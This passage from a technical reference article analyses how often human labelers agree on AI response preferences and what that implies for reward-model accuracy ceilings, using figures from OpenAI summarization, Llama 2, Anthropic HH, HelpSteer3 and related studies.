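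In practice p has to be estimated from votes, and a small number of votes makes items look more certain than they are. Ishida and colleagues prove that the resulting estimate of the lowest possible error is biased, and that the bias shrinks as the number of labelers grows. With three labels per pair the bias is severe. If three people vote by tossing coins, on average a quarter of their votes are in the minority, although the lowest possible error is a half. With three votes, the average minority share is always half the disagreement rate, whatever the mixture of pairs (calculated for this reference). At 72% agreement this gives an estimated error of 14% and a ceiling of 86%, which is above the highest ceiling that 72% agreement allows.

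Ishida and colleagues show that the bias disappears if a separate signal indicates which answer most people would choose, because the researcher no longer has to infer it from the same votes. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) applies a similar corrected estimate to emotion labels.

Most published estimates of the best possible error are for easier judgments than which AI response is better. Ishida and colleagues estimated it at about 3.5% for separating tops, shirts, coats and dresses from everything else in a set of small clothing images that many people had labeled. For decisions to accept or reject papers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, their estimates range from 6.8% in 2017 to 9.6% in 2022. The ICLR estimates rely on the strong assumption that reviewers' scores determine a probability of acceptance and the chair's decision is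 then a random draw. Preference labels are noisier than either, with a best possible error of at least 15% even at 75% agreement.

Preferences about images offer a closer comparison. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional graphic designers compare designs from four image generators, with five designers judging each pair. The researchers estimate a single-rater ceiling of 74.1% pairwise accuracy, and their model, trained on this data, reached 61.1%. The model erred on about 39% of pairs and a predictor at the ceiling would err on about 26%, so noisy labels account for roughly two thirds of the model's errors (calculated for this reference).

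### Noise and differing tastes

The calculations so far assume that everyone has the same view and expresses it unreliably. People may instead want different things. Suppose that 70% of people favor A, 30% favor B, and each person picks their own favorite 95% of the time. A randomly drawn labeler then picks A with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%. Two different people agree 56% of the time, which makes the two responses look nearly tied. But each person, if asked again later, repeats their own choice 90% of the time.

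A pair with a small gap and one shared taste looks the same. If Δ is 0.75, 68% of labels also go to A and two people also agree 56% of the time. Labels from different people can't distinguish the two cases, whether there is one label per pair or many, because 22 votes would split about 15 to 7 either way. Distinguishing them requires the same person to judge the pair again. If the disagreement is all noise, people agree with themselves 56% of the time, no more often than they agree with others.

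*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes this situation formally. Each labeler has their own scores and chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and developers pool everyone's labels to train one reward model. In the 70/30 example, a person who is 95% reliable has a score difference of 2.9 in one direction or the other. The pooled labels push the reward model towards a margin of 0.75 in favor of A, which differs from every individual's score difference and from the average of 1.2 in favor of A (calculated for this reference).

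The Bradley–Terry formula can hold even when every labeler is perfectly consistent. Sun and colleagues derive it by assuming that each person adds a fixed personal bias to the score of each response and always picks the higher total, so the only randomness is in who is asked. Such people would agree with themselves 100% of the time and with each other 61% of the time at Δ = 1. Sun and colleagues also note that the same formula follows if the randomness lies elsewhere, so a good fit to Bradley–Terry is no evidence about whether disagreement comes from noise or taste.

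Asking people to label the same item twice provides that evidence. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that measuring both people's agreement with themselves and their agreement with each other can separate the sources of disagreement, but its review of language-processing research found that self-agreement is extremely rarely reported. The available figures suggest that some disagreement between people is stable. In *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, people agreed with their own earlier labels more often than with other people's in all but one dataset, which contained many low-quality Spanish labels. Part of this difference may be due to memory, since someone who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it.

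Showing that people fall into distinct camps requires following the same people across many pairs. High self-agreement isn't enough, as Sun and colleagues' consistent labelers show. Zhu and colleagues distinguish random ratings, a weak shared preference with individual noise, and groups with clashing tastes, all of which can produce the same overall disagreement. One of their tests looks for cycles, where most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If everyone shares one set of scores, cycles can appear only by chance in a small panel, but three groups with different rankings can produce them reliably. The designers in their study judged nine criteria, and all nine showed more structure than random ratings would produce.

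Information about the labelers can also help. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses labelers' backgrounds to filter out careless labels while keeping systematic disagreement between groups. It recovered the underlying answers better than standard ways of combining labels, but the test used synthetic data in which the groups differed in the way the method assumes.

### When the assumptions fail

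The bounds on the ceiling assume that labelers judge independently and are interchangeable, and that the predictor doesn't know which labeler produced a label. Each assumption fails in some real datasets, and the effects differ.

Independence fails if one labeler can see another's answer. Suppose two people would agree on 60% of pairs if they labeled independently, but the second copies the first on a fifth of pairs. Measured agreement rises to 68%, and the formula's upper limit on the accuracy ceiling rises from 72% to 80%, although the labels are no more predictable.

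Labelers can also agree because they share a bias. If 80% of them pick the longer of two equally good responses, two labelers agree 68% of the time, and a predictor can match a labeler 80% of the time. Both figures reflect a preference for length. Here p measures what labelers choose, so it indicates quality only to the extent that their choices do.

Careless labeling lowers both agreement and the share of labelers who pick the better response, but the bounds still hold. *How Humans Help LLMs* models a labeler who sometimes judges a pair carefully, in line with the population's choice probability, and otherwise flips a coin. If labelers flip a coin on 20% of pairs with Δ = 2, the share picking the better response falls from 88% to 80% and agreement falls from 79% to 69% (calculated for this reference). In an ordinary dataset, these pairs would look like pairs with a smaller gap. Checking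 labelers against an expert is unreliable because a careful labeler may legitimately prefer the other response, so the paper proposes monitoring whether labelers are consistent with themselves.

Labelers aren't interchangeable if one group supplies the agreement figure and another supplies the test labels. Suppose a careful group picks the better response in each pair with 95% probability, and a less careful group does so with 70% probability. The two groups agree 68% of the time, so the formula puts the ceiling at no more than 80%, but a predictor tested on the careful group's labels could reach 95%. The lower bound still holds, because each group's labels can serve as predictions of the other's. Anthropic's 63% is the agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. It implies a ceiling of at least 63%, but the upper limit of 75.5% holds only if the two groups judge alike, and there is reason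 to doubt that they do.

Ishida and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when an image classifier made fewer errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, than they had estimated was possible. Their estimate came from about 50 people per image who had seen only the shrunken version, while the original labels came from image searches whose results people had then checked. The new labelers were less certain, so the estimated error was too high for the original labels. When the researchers drew test labels from the new votes instead, the classifier's error matched the estimate or slightly exceeded it. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) extends the method and treats this kind of shift between labeling processes as one of its main difficulties.

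The ceiling also rises if the predictor is given information about whose label it is predicting. In the 70/30 example, a predictor given only the two responses does best by always predicting A, which is right 68% of the time. One that is also given each person's taste can be right 95% of the time. Most reward models give a response the same score no matter who is judging it, so their ceiling in this example is 68%.

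A majority label can hide this problem. In the same example, always saying A would match the majority of a large panel almost every time but match the settled preference of only 70% of its members. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a method called disagreement deconvolution, which scores a classifier against each labeler's own stable opinion instead of the combined label. This drastically reduced classifiers' reported performance on tasks where people's opinions differ, such as judging social media content.

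## Human agreement on easy and hard pairs

The Bradley–Terry model predicts that two labelers will agree on little more than half of pairs when the responses are close in quality, and on about nine in ten when one is much better. An overall agreement rate can't confirm this because it averages over every pair in a dataset. To test the prediction, researchers have grouped pairs by difficulty, based on either which systems wrote the responses or how strongly a labeler said they preferred one.

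### How the OpenAI team prepared its labelers

In their 2020 work on Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues reported agreement rates for several kinds of pairs. They considered agreement when choosing and training their judges, which affects how to interpret the rates.

The researchers started by comparing many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labelers, talked through the disagreements and drafted instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six criteria, with the more important ones near the top: whether the summary represents the post well, reads clearly, gets the facts right, serves the same purpose as the post, is short, and matches the post's style.

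New labelers came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling companies. They began with paid practice on a shared set of summaries, and for some comparisons they were told right away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only people who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the lowest performers. Throughout the project, labelers could discuss difficult comparisons in a chat room, at office hours and occasionally on video calls.

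Once labelers had started on real comparisons, 10 to 20% of each person's questions came from a pool that other labelers also judged. The researchers used this pool to calculate how often labelers agreed and to show them cases where they had differed. The researchers based agreement only on which summary each person preferred, ignoring the 9-point confidence ratings.

This process should give higher agreement than untrained people would reach, because the labelers had learned one team's standard and kept their jobs partly by applying it.

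### Agreement by type of pair

The researchers found that the hardest pairs consisted of two summaries by the same model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to score well with a reward model. The easiest pairs consisted of a human-written summary and one by the baseline, a model trained only to imitate human summaries. In both cases, the models wrote at a high "temperature", a setting that makes their choice of words more random.

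| Judges | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | Two summaries by one trained model | about 65% |
| Two researchers | Baseline summary and human-written summary | about 80% |
| Two researchers | Pairs they had discussed with each other | about 95% |
| Researcher and least skilled labelers | Two summaries by one trained model | about 65% |
| Researcher and most skilled labelers | Baseline summary and human-written summary | about 85% |
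| Researcher and labeler | All training data (estimate) | 73 ± 3% |
| Two labelers | All training data | 72% |
| Two labelers | Main evaluation, models against human-written summaries | 73 ± 2% |

The researchers' agreement with each other is the most useful measure of the effect of difficulty, because the same small group judged both the hardest and the easiest pairs. Their agreement was 15 points higher on the easiest pairs. The 20-point range in agreement between labelers and researchers also reflects differences in labeler skill, since it runs from the weakest labelers on the hardest pairs to the best labelers on the easiest.

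Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would agree 65% of the time if every pair had a quality gap of 1.2, and 80% of the time if every pair had a gap of 2.1. If the gaps instead follow a bell curve centered on zero, these agreement rates correspond to standard deviations of about 1.5 and 3.6. On either assumption, the typical gap is roughly twice as large among the easy pairs as among the hard ones (calculated for this reference). Even when the same model wrote both summaries, agreement was well above the 50% expected by chance.

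The difference may be more than 15 points, because leaving out comparisons where either judge had no preference probably raised agreement more on the hard pairs than on the easy ones.

The exact size of the 15-point difference is uncertain because of sampling error. The paper gives no error ranges for 65% and 80%, but it does give 73% ± 4 for researchers judging pairs of baseline summaries, the kind with the most researcher labels. An error of 4 points implies about 120 comparisons. If the hardest and easiest groups had 120 each, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 6 points, or more with fewer comparisons (calculated for this reference). The direction of the difference is fairly certain, but its true size could easily be 5 or 25 points.

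### Style, length and discussion

The easy pairs differ from the hard ones in style as well as quality. Two summaries by the same model tend to be similar in style and length, while a person's summary often reads differently from a model's. In one of the paper's examples, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. The human-written summary says he is terrified and that the date comes after three years in a relationship. The baseline's summary leaves out the fear and mentions that he met the girl a few days ago. Both end with nearly the same questions. Two judges might prefer the same summary because they like the same style, even if both summaries are about equally useful to a reader.

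Length is a related problem. To reduce its effect, the team used only posts whose original summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even so, differences in length accounted for about a third of their larger trained model's advantage over its baseline.

The main evaluation provides a rough check on how much style matters. Labelers compared models' summaries with human-written ones, so nearly every pair had the same kind of style contrast as the easy pairs, and labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. They agreed 72% of the time in the training data, where far fewer pairs had that contrast. Among the comparisons used for the team's third reward model, half involved a human-written summary and over a third compared two samples from the same model (calculated for this reference). If a style contrast were enough to produce 80% agreement, agreement in the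 main evaluation should have been well above agreement in the training data.

A more likely explanation is that the easy pairs included more bad summaries. The researchers found that the baseline wrote worse summaries at high temperatures, and the main evaluation used the lowest temperature. This is only an inference, because labelers judged the evaluation pairs while researchers judged the easy ones.

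In the main evaluation, labelers preferred the summaries of a much larger imitation-trained model to human-written ones 43% of the time. A win rate that close to half could mean that the two sources were nearly always tied or that each was often clearly better, and the 73% agreement rate suggests the latter. So two systems with similar average quality can still produce many easy pairs, and the win rate between them is a poor guide to how often labelers will agree.

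The hard pairs also came from a better model. Labelers preferred summaries from the team's smaller trained model to human-written ones 61% of the time, so a typical hard pair contained two fairly good summaries. Two good summaries might be harder to tell apart than two mediocre ones with the same quality gap, and this design can't separate that effect from the effect of the gap.

The researchers reached 95% agreement after discussing the comparisons, so their judgments were no longer independent. One may have pointed out a factual error that the other had missed, or one may have given way. Either would raise agreement, but only the first is evidence about the summaries. The figure suggests that few of the team's disagreements came from firmly opposed tastes, since an hour of discussion rarely removes those, though colleagues who had written the instructions together were unlikely to have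 such tastes anyway.

### What majority labels reveal about the noise

Stiennon and colleagues found that a single label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority of three labels matched it 77% of the time. That is close to the 78% expected if every pair is equally noisy and the 75.5% expected if quality gaps follow a bell curve. It is further from the 72% expected if people agree unanimously on some pairs and choose at random on the rest.

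By the majority formula, three votes can beat one by at most 6.25 points on any pair, which happens when about 85% of labelers prefer the same response. An average gain of 5 points therefore requires that at least 80% of the pairs be neither unanimous nor evenly split (calculated for this reference). Most disagreement in this dataset seems to come from pairs on which people lean one way without being sure.

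This fits the agreement rates by difficulty. Suppose half the pairs are hard, with 65% agreement, and half are easy, with 80%. If the pairs within each half are equally noisy, a majority of three would gain 5.6 points over a single label (calculated for this reference). So pairs can differ a good deal in difficulty and still give a gain close to the one observed.

The majority result calls for caution because the paper doesn't report how many pairs it rests on, only that they came from the part of the training data with enough shared comparisons. With 120 pairs, a rate of 77% has a standard error of about 4 points, which is too large to rule out 72%. With 450 pairs, the standard error falls to about 2 points and 72% becomes unlikely. These standard errors somewhat overstate the uncertainty in the comparison, because the single labels and the majorities came from the same pairs and part of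 the sampling error cancels out.

The new judge was also a researcher, not a fourth labeler, and the predictions assume that researchers pick the better summary as often as labelers do. If researchers were more reliable, three votes would gain more. If they never made mistakes, the largest possible gain on a pair would be 9.6 points, and only about half the pairs would need to be of the in-between kind (calculated for this reference). There is no sign in the available figures that researchers were more reliable, since they agreed with each other 73% of the time on baseline pairs and labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time overall. But labelers had trained on the researchers' choices, so mistakes that both groups shared wouldn't show up in these figures.

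### Systems that are close or far apart in quality

A more recent study, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), sorted pairs in much the same way, but with responses far longer than a Reddit summary. They were research reports that AI systems had written in answer to computer science questions. The team at the Allen Institute for AI hired five experts, four of them with PhDs. An expert took 45 to 50 minutes to read three reports on one question and give them gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking gives three pairs, and two experts judged every pair.

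The researchers then calculated agreement for different subsets of the six systems, using the experts' own overall ranking to decide which systems were close.

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% |
| The three best | 57.0% |
| The best, one in the middle and the worst | 64.1% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% |
| All six | 55.0% |

Agreement was 18 points higher when experts compared the best system with the worst than when they compared the two best, similar to the 15-point difference among OpenAI's researchers. All the rates are lower than in the summary work, partly because it counts as a disagreement when one expert gives two reports the same medal and the other gives them different medals. Hwang and colleagues say that giving half credit in such cases raises the overall rate from 55.0% to 82.9%. This can't be right as described, because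 half credit on the remaining 45% of pairs would add at most 22.5 points. The figure fits full credit, which would mean that on 28% of pairs one expert gave a tie and the other chose a report, and on 17% they chose opposite reports. If the experts had broken ties by tossing a coin, agreement would have been at most 69% (calculated for this reference), which is within the usual range.

The comparison has the same confound as the summary study. The two best systems were versions of the institute's own report writer, so their reports probably resembled each other in style and structure as well as in quality. The best and worst systems had different designs and aims.

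The samples are also small. The 600 pairs cover 15 possible pairings of systems, or about 40 each if the researchers sampled them evenly. The 18-point difference would then have a standard error of about 11 points (calculated for this reference). The researchers also picked the best and worst systems using the same judgments they measured agreement on, so chance runs of votes for or against a system would make agreement on the best-worst pairing look higher than it is.

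Agreement across all six systems was also no higher than for the two best. If agreement depended only on distance in the ranking, it should have been higher, since the full set includes many wider gaps. Hwang and colleagues attribute part of the low rate to the research assistant Elicit, whose reports they had reformatted, but leaving it out raises the overall rate only to 57.0%. The experts also gave different weight to different qualities. One mostly preferred reports that covered the question fully and stayed on topic, while another cared more about whether citations supported the claims. Two such experts can disagree about a pair of systems that are far apart on each quality, if each system is ahead on a different one.

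The authors conclude that interpreting an agreement rate requires knowing which systems produced the responses. The published rates in their survey of similar benchmarks support this. Expert agreement was 68% on two benchmarks, one comparing three systems and the other four, and 84% on another that compared three. The projects also used different experts, questions and rules for ties, so differences among the systems are only one possible cause of the different rates.

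### Preference strength and model accuracy in Llama 2

Sorting pairs by how strongly labelers say they prefer one response avoids guessing the quality gap from who wrote the responses. The best-known figures of this kind come from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), the report on Meta's second generation of open language models. Labelers wrote a prompt, received responses from two variants of the model and picked the better one. They then rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better or unsure".

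Meta's team trained reward models on these choices and checked how often the models picked the response that the labeler had picked.

| Labeler's rating | Helpfulness model trained on choices only | Final helpfulness model | Final safety model, on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
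| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Accuracy falls with each step down in preference strength, and at the weakest level the models do only slightly better than a coin toss. The final models were trained on the ratings as well as the choices, using a penalty that set a wider target margin when the labeler had reported a stronger preference. This helped a little on clear pairs. A version trained with even wider margins did slightly worse on the closest pairs than one trained on choices alone.

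Labelers also marked each response in the safety data as safe or unsafe, which gives another way to sort pairs. The final safety model agreed with the labeler on 94.3% of pairs where the preferred response was safe and the other unsafe, 56.9% where both were safe, and 59.9% where both were unsafe. The 94.3% figure is probably slightly too high, because Touvron and colleagues left out of the test every pair in which the labeler had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

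These figures measure how often a model matches one person's label, not how often people agree with each other. The reward model was 79.1% accurate on pairs where one response was labeled significantly better, but we can't tell how many of the 21% it missed were because the labels were noisy and how many were because the model hadn't learned what people value. The team says people also agree with each other more often on distinct responses than on similar ones, but gives no figures.

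A subtler problem is that one labeler supplied both the choice and its strength, so the same error can affect both. Suppose the gap a labeler perceives is the true gap plus some error. Large perceived gaps then come partly from large true gaps and partly from errors in the same direction. If errors vary as much as true gaps do and both follow a bell curve, the true gap is on average half the perceived one (calculated for this reference). A labeler who misread one of the responses might report a strong preference for the wrong one, and the pair would appear in the table as an easy one that the model got wrong.

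Labelers also use the scale differently. If careful people tend to say "slightly better" and hasty people tend to say "significantly better", a disproportionate share of the strong ratings will be careless. Both problems make agreement on pairs with wide quality gaps look lower than it really is. To avoid them, a researcher needs to sort the pairs by one person's ratings and measure agreement using another person's choices.

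### How the mix of easy and hard pairs changed

Meta collected its 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Over that time, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" ratings rose sharply, while the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to each batch using responses from a better version of the model, so that labelers increasingly had to choose between two responses of equally high quality.

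Other changes over the same period could each have made people less sure. The team asked labelers to begin with fairly simple prompts and move towards harder ones, and the reward model's scores for responses to later prompts declined, which suggests that those prompts were indeed harder. The number of labelers also grew. The average response went from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last, and conversations as a whole nearly doubled in length.

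Whatever the cause, agreement measured early in a project probably overstates agreement later. Similarly, a reward model that keeps improving may still have lower accuracy on the newest batch because that batch has more close pairs. The 2023 figures come from models far weaker than today's, and the 2026 experts' 55.3% agreement on the two best report writers suggests that comparing strong systems hasn't become any easier.

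### Does one labeler's strength predict another's choice?

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) includes the test missing from the Llama 2 paper. The researchers used HelpSteer3, a public Nvidia dataset in which several labelers judge each pair and rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. They set aside one labeler at a time and kept only the cases where all the others had chosen the same response. They then sorted these cases by the others' average preference strength and checked whether the held-out labeler agreed.

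| Average strength given by the other labelers | Held-out labels | Same choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement is higher on easy pairs than on hard ones, as expected, and the difference is nearly the same in a larger part of the dataset. But the agreement rates are far higher than any others in the literature. The rule that the other labelers had to agree is an obvious possible cause, but it has less effect than it seems to because it doesn't remove any pairs. With three labelers per pair, at least two are always on the same side. A unanimous pair contributes three held-out labels, while a pair that splits two to one contributes only the dissenter's.

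The published counts match this exactly if every pair had three labelers. In that case, 2,349 pairs would be unanimous and 118 split, which gives 7,165 held-out labels, 118 of them dissenting. Any two labelers would agree on 96.8% of pairs (calculated for this reference), compared with the typical 60 to 75%. At 72% agreement, three labelers would be unanimous on only 58% of pairs, compared with 95% here.

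People don't normally agree this often, so the released data had probably lost many of its disagreements before the audit began. The strongest sign is that none of the 3,929 labels in the two upper groups was a dissenting vote, even though people occasionally misread a response or click the wrong button on very easy pairs. A rule that deletes pairs whose ratings are far apart would produce this pattern. It would delete a pair with two strong votes for A and one vote for B, but keep a pair with two weak votes for A and one weak vote for B.

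If that is what happened, the audit mainly reflects how the dataset was cleaned and can't show how much agreement rises with preference strength in ordinary labels. Khorasani and colleagues note that their result depends on the other labelers agreeing, and that it can't distinguish a wide quality gap from unusually low noise.

### The same person, three days later

Researchers can also study the effect of preference strength by asking the same person twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is about chatbots that remember facts about their users. People compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their personal details and one without. They could rate either answer much better or slightly better, or rate the two about the same.

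Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). They repeated 34 of the 46 choices they had first marked "much better" (73.9%) and 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (58.6%).

The 15-point difference is again in the expected direction, but its standard error is about 11 points (calculated for this reference), so chance could easily produce a gap this large. The true uncertainty is larger, because only ten people made the 75 judgments and one unusually inconsistent participant could move either figure by several points.

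The low rate for slight preferences is a little better than it looks, because someone who first preferred A and later called the two answers about the same would count as inconsistent. Participants in the full study called the answers about the same in 18% of judgments. Someone who guessed the second time, choosing ties at that rate, would repeat the original preference only 41% of the time (calculated for this reference). Even slight preferences therefore seem to carry some information, although 29 cases are too few to show how much.

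The overall self-agreement rate of 68% falls within the 60 to 75% range in which two different people usually agree. For judgments like these, a person's own inconsistency is therefore large enough to explain ordinary levels of disagreement between people without any difference in taste. This doesn't show that people's tastes are the same, because each participant judged answers based on their own memories and nobody else judged those pairs. Some participants may also have remembered their earlier answers.

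The choice of pairs also limits the result. A language model selected 15 of each participant's 100 candidate pairs, choosing those whose answers differed most because of the personal details. Participants still changed their minds on almost a third of these pairs. Answers with very different content can be close in quality, so such pairs aren't necessarily easy to judge.

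## Reward-model margin as a measure of the gap

Researchers can also sort pairs by difficulty using a reward model's margin, which doesn't depend on who wrote the responses or on how one labeler used a rating scale. The questions are whether people agree more on pairs with wide margins and whether the margin measures anything the labels didn't already contain.

### Accuracy at each margin

Researchers train a reward model on some preference pairs and use it to score others held out of training. They group the held-out pairs by margin and count how often labelers chose the higher-scored response in each group. If the model is calibrated, this share equals the Bradley–Terry probability for the group's margin. The pairs have to be held out because a model can partly memorize its training labels, which makes its margins on those pairs misleadingly wide.

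The best-known plot of this kind is in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic's researchers held out 35% of the data for this plot, instead of their usual 5%, to get better statistics. A model trained and tested only on helpfulness comparisons followed the formula very closely. A model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons was slightly under-confident, meaning labelers chose the higher-scored response a little more often than the margin predicted.

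The researchers also convert margins into Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and one unit of margin multiplies the odds by e, so one unit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. A system that leads another by 100 points wins 64% of comparisons on average, the same rate as a margin of 0.58 gives.

Anthropic's researchers dropped the weakest preferences from both the training data and this test, so the reward model can be calibrated on the remaining pairs and still overstate how one-sided people's choices are in general. Suppose that at a margin of 1, a fifth of all labels were of the weakest kind and matched the higher score 55% of the time, about the rate for the weakest ratings in Llama 2. Accuracy on all the labels would then be about 69%, compared with 73% on the ones Anthropic kept (calculated for this reference). This difference is probably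 largest at middling margins, because accuracy near a margin of zero is close to 50% with or without the weak labels, and wide margins have few weak labels to drop.

### From accuracy to agreement between people

Accuracy at a given margin measures how often one person's choice matches the model's. Treated as the probability that a person picks the model's preferred response, it also gives an estimate of how often two people agree. A margin of 1 then means 73% accuracy but about 61% agreement between people. The usual agreement rates of 60 to 75% correspond to margins of about 1.0 to 1.8, and 90% agreement requires a margin of 2.9 (calculated for this reference).

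This conversion gives the lowest agreement consistent with the accuracy, and the true figure can be much higher. A calibrated model may give a pair a small margin because people disagree or because it hasn't learned what they want. For example, a group of pairs might have a margin of 1 and 73% accuracy. If 73% of people favor the higher-scored response on every pair, two people agree 61% of the time. If people are unanimous on every pair and the model is wrong on 27% of them, two people agree 100% of the time. The plot looks identical in both cases. A model that gives every pair a margin of zero is also perfectly calibrated, but it provides no information about the quality gap.

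*DualEval* (2026) scored the same pairs with two reward models, one proprietary and one public, and checked the scores against people's votes in arena comparisons, leaving out ties. The last two columns, calculated for this reference, give the lowest rate at which people could agree with each other, given each model's accuracy.

| Domain | Pairs | Public model's accuracy | Proprietary model's accuracy | Lowest agreement, from public model | Lowest agreement, from proprietary model |
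|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57.3% | 73.9% | 51% | 61% |
| Math | 120 | 70.8% | 87.5% | 59% | 78% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 65.5% | 71.5% | 55% | 59% |
| Generic | 376 | 59.6% | 74.2% | 52% | 62% |

The people and the pairs are the same for both models, so the two estimates for each domain differ only because one model predicts votes better. Two voters would have to agree on at least 61% of the coding pairs, give or take sampling error, although someone with only the public model might conclude that people choose between coding answers almost at random. The minimum for math comes from only 120 pairs and could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 88%.

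Anthropic's reward models were also still improving with more data and parameters, so some of their uncertainty must have come from their own limitations. The 61% at a margin of 1 is therefore probably a little low for Anthropic's crowdworkers, although leaving out the weakest preferences pushes the estimate up.

### When both responses score highly

Anthropic's researchers also measured accuracy on only the pairs in which both responses scored above some threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three explanations. Telling two sophisticated responses apart may be harder and require a more capable model. The training data has few very good responses to learn from. Finally, the margin between two high-scoring responses is usually narrower.

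Of the three explanations, only narrower margins concern the quality gap, and they should lower agreement between people as well as the model's accuracy. The other two concern the model, and people might still agree on pairs that are hard for it. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring pairs with the same margin would help separate these effects, because accuracy would be the same in both groups if narrow margins were the whole explanation. The researchers say their models become less calibrated at high scores, which they attribute to a lack of data there. This suggests that narrow margins are only part of the explanation.

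They found a similar decline as the responses improved. Their final helpfulness and harmlessness model was 74% accurate on comparisons of responses from their starting model, 70% accurate when an earlier reward model had picked the best of several candidate responses (most often 16), and 67% accurate on responses from models they had trained with reinforcement learning. If no predictor could have matched the labels more often, and the gaps had followed a bell curve, two people would have agreed on about 65%, 61% and 58% of these pairs (calculated for this reference). A better predictor was probably possible, so actual agreement was probably higher. These were 2022 models, and the decline fits what Meta's team saw across its weekly batches for Llama 2.

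### Ten reward models and GPT-4's labels

A single reward model's margin depends partly on arbitrary details of training, such as the order of the examples. To reduce this effect, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different random orders and averaged their margins. Each margin is the score of the response the labeler chose minus the score of the one the labeler rejected, so a negative margin means that the models favored the rejected response.

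The average margins look sensible on the paper's examples. When a user requested an outdoor running routine, both responses asked a short question about what the user wanted, and the margin was 0.003. When a user requested a singer's home address, the labeler preferred a refusal to a response that offered an address, and the margin was 9.16.

About 25% of the training pairs had a negative average margin. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that many of these labels may be wrong, but noisy preferences alone would produce the same result. If people choose the higher-scored response 75% of the time, the other 25% of labels will have a negative margin even if nobody made a mistake.

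The researchers then sorted validation pairs by average margin and asked GPT-4 to label them. GPT-4 matched the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of pairs with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins. The closest pairs are those with margins near zero. In the lowest group, the models scored the response that the labeler had rejected much higher, and GPT-4 agreed with the models on about 84% of these pairs.

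GPT-4 usually chose the higher-scored response when the margin was wide in either direction, and the original labels were close to random, by GPT-4's standard, when the margin was near zero. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. With 500 pairs, 54.4% is only about two standard errors above chance (calculated for this reference). However, these results measure agreement between a person and GPT-4, which may share some of the reward models' preferences, such as a preference for longer responses. Wang and colleagues call GPT-4's labels imperfect.

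Averaging ten models also can't remove errors that all ten learned from the same labels. The spread among their margins measures how much training order matters, and is weak evidence of how people would split. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) built an ensemble in which the share of reward functions that prefer a response should match the share of people who do. They train each new function on the errors left by the earlier ones. Their ensembles came closer to the actual vote splits than the best possible single function that picks the higher-scored response. That comparison somewhat favors the ensemble, because a single function used this way can only predict 0% or 100%, while a calibrated margin can predict 70%.

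### Scales that differ between models

A margin of 1 from one reward model may not mean the same as a margin of 1 from another, because models differ in how widely their scores are spread. Anthropic's researchers subtracted each model's average score before comparing models, but this doesn't change the spread.

Reward models can give the same pair different margins partly because some models are more accurate than others. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) compared reward models on Anthropic's data and found that the more accurate ones had margins spread more widely and evenly. The weakest was 58.9% accurate and the strongest 72.0%. If both were calibrated and each gave every pair a margin of the same size, those margins would be 0.36 and 0.95 (calculated for this reference). The stronger model's margin would be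 more than twice as large for the same pairs.

Qin and colleagues found that reward-model margins clustered near zero. GPT-4 graded how much better the chosen response was on four levels, and its grades were more evenly spread. They see the clustering as a weakness of the reward models, and it may partly be one. But a calibrated model should give narrow margins to a dataset full of close pairs, and GPT-4's grades are not estimates of how people would vote.

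Training methods also change the scale of the margin. Touvron and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues all subtract a target from the margin when computing the training penalty, to make models separate clearly different responses. With a target of 1, a pair on which 73% of people prefer A gets its lowest penalty at a margin of 1.65, compared with 1 when there is no target. The Bradley–Terry formula would convert 1.65 to 84% (calculated for this reference). The ranking of responses can therefore improve while the margins no longer predict the vote.

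Researchers can correct the scale by fitting it to data. *WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model learned from people's everyday interactions with chatbots. The researchers converted its margins into probabilities with the formula

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a × margin + b))).

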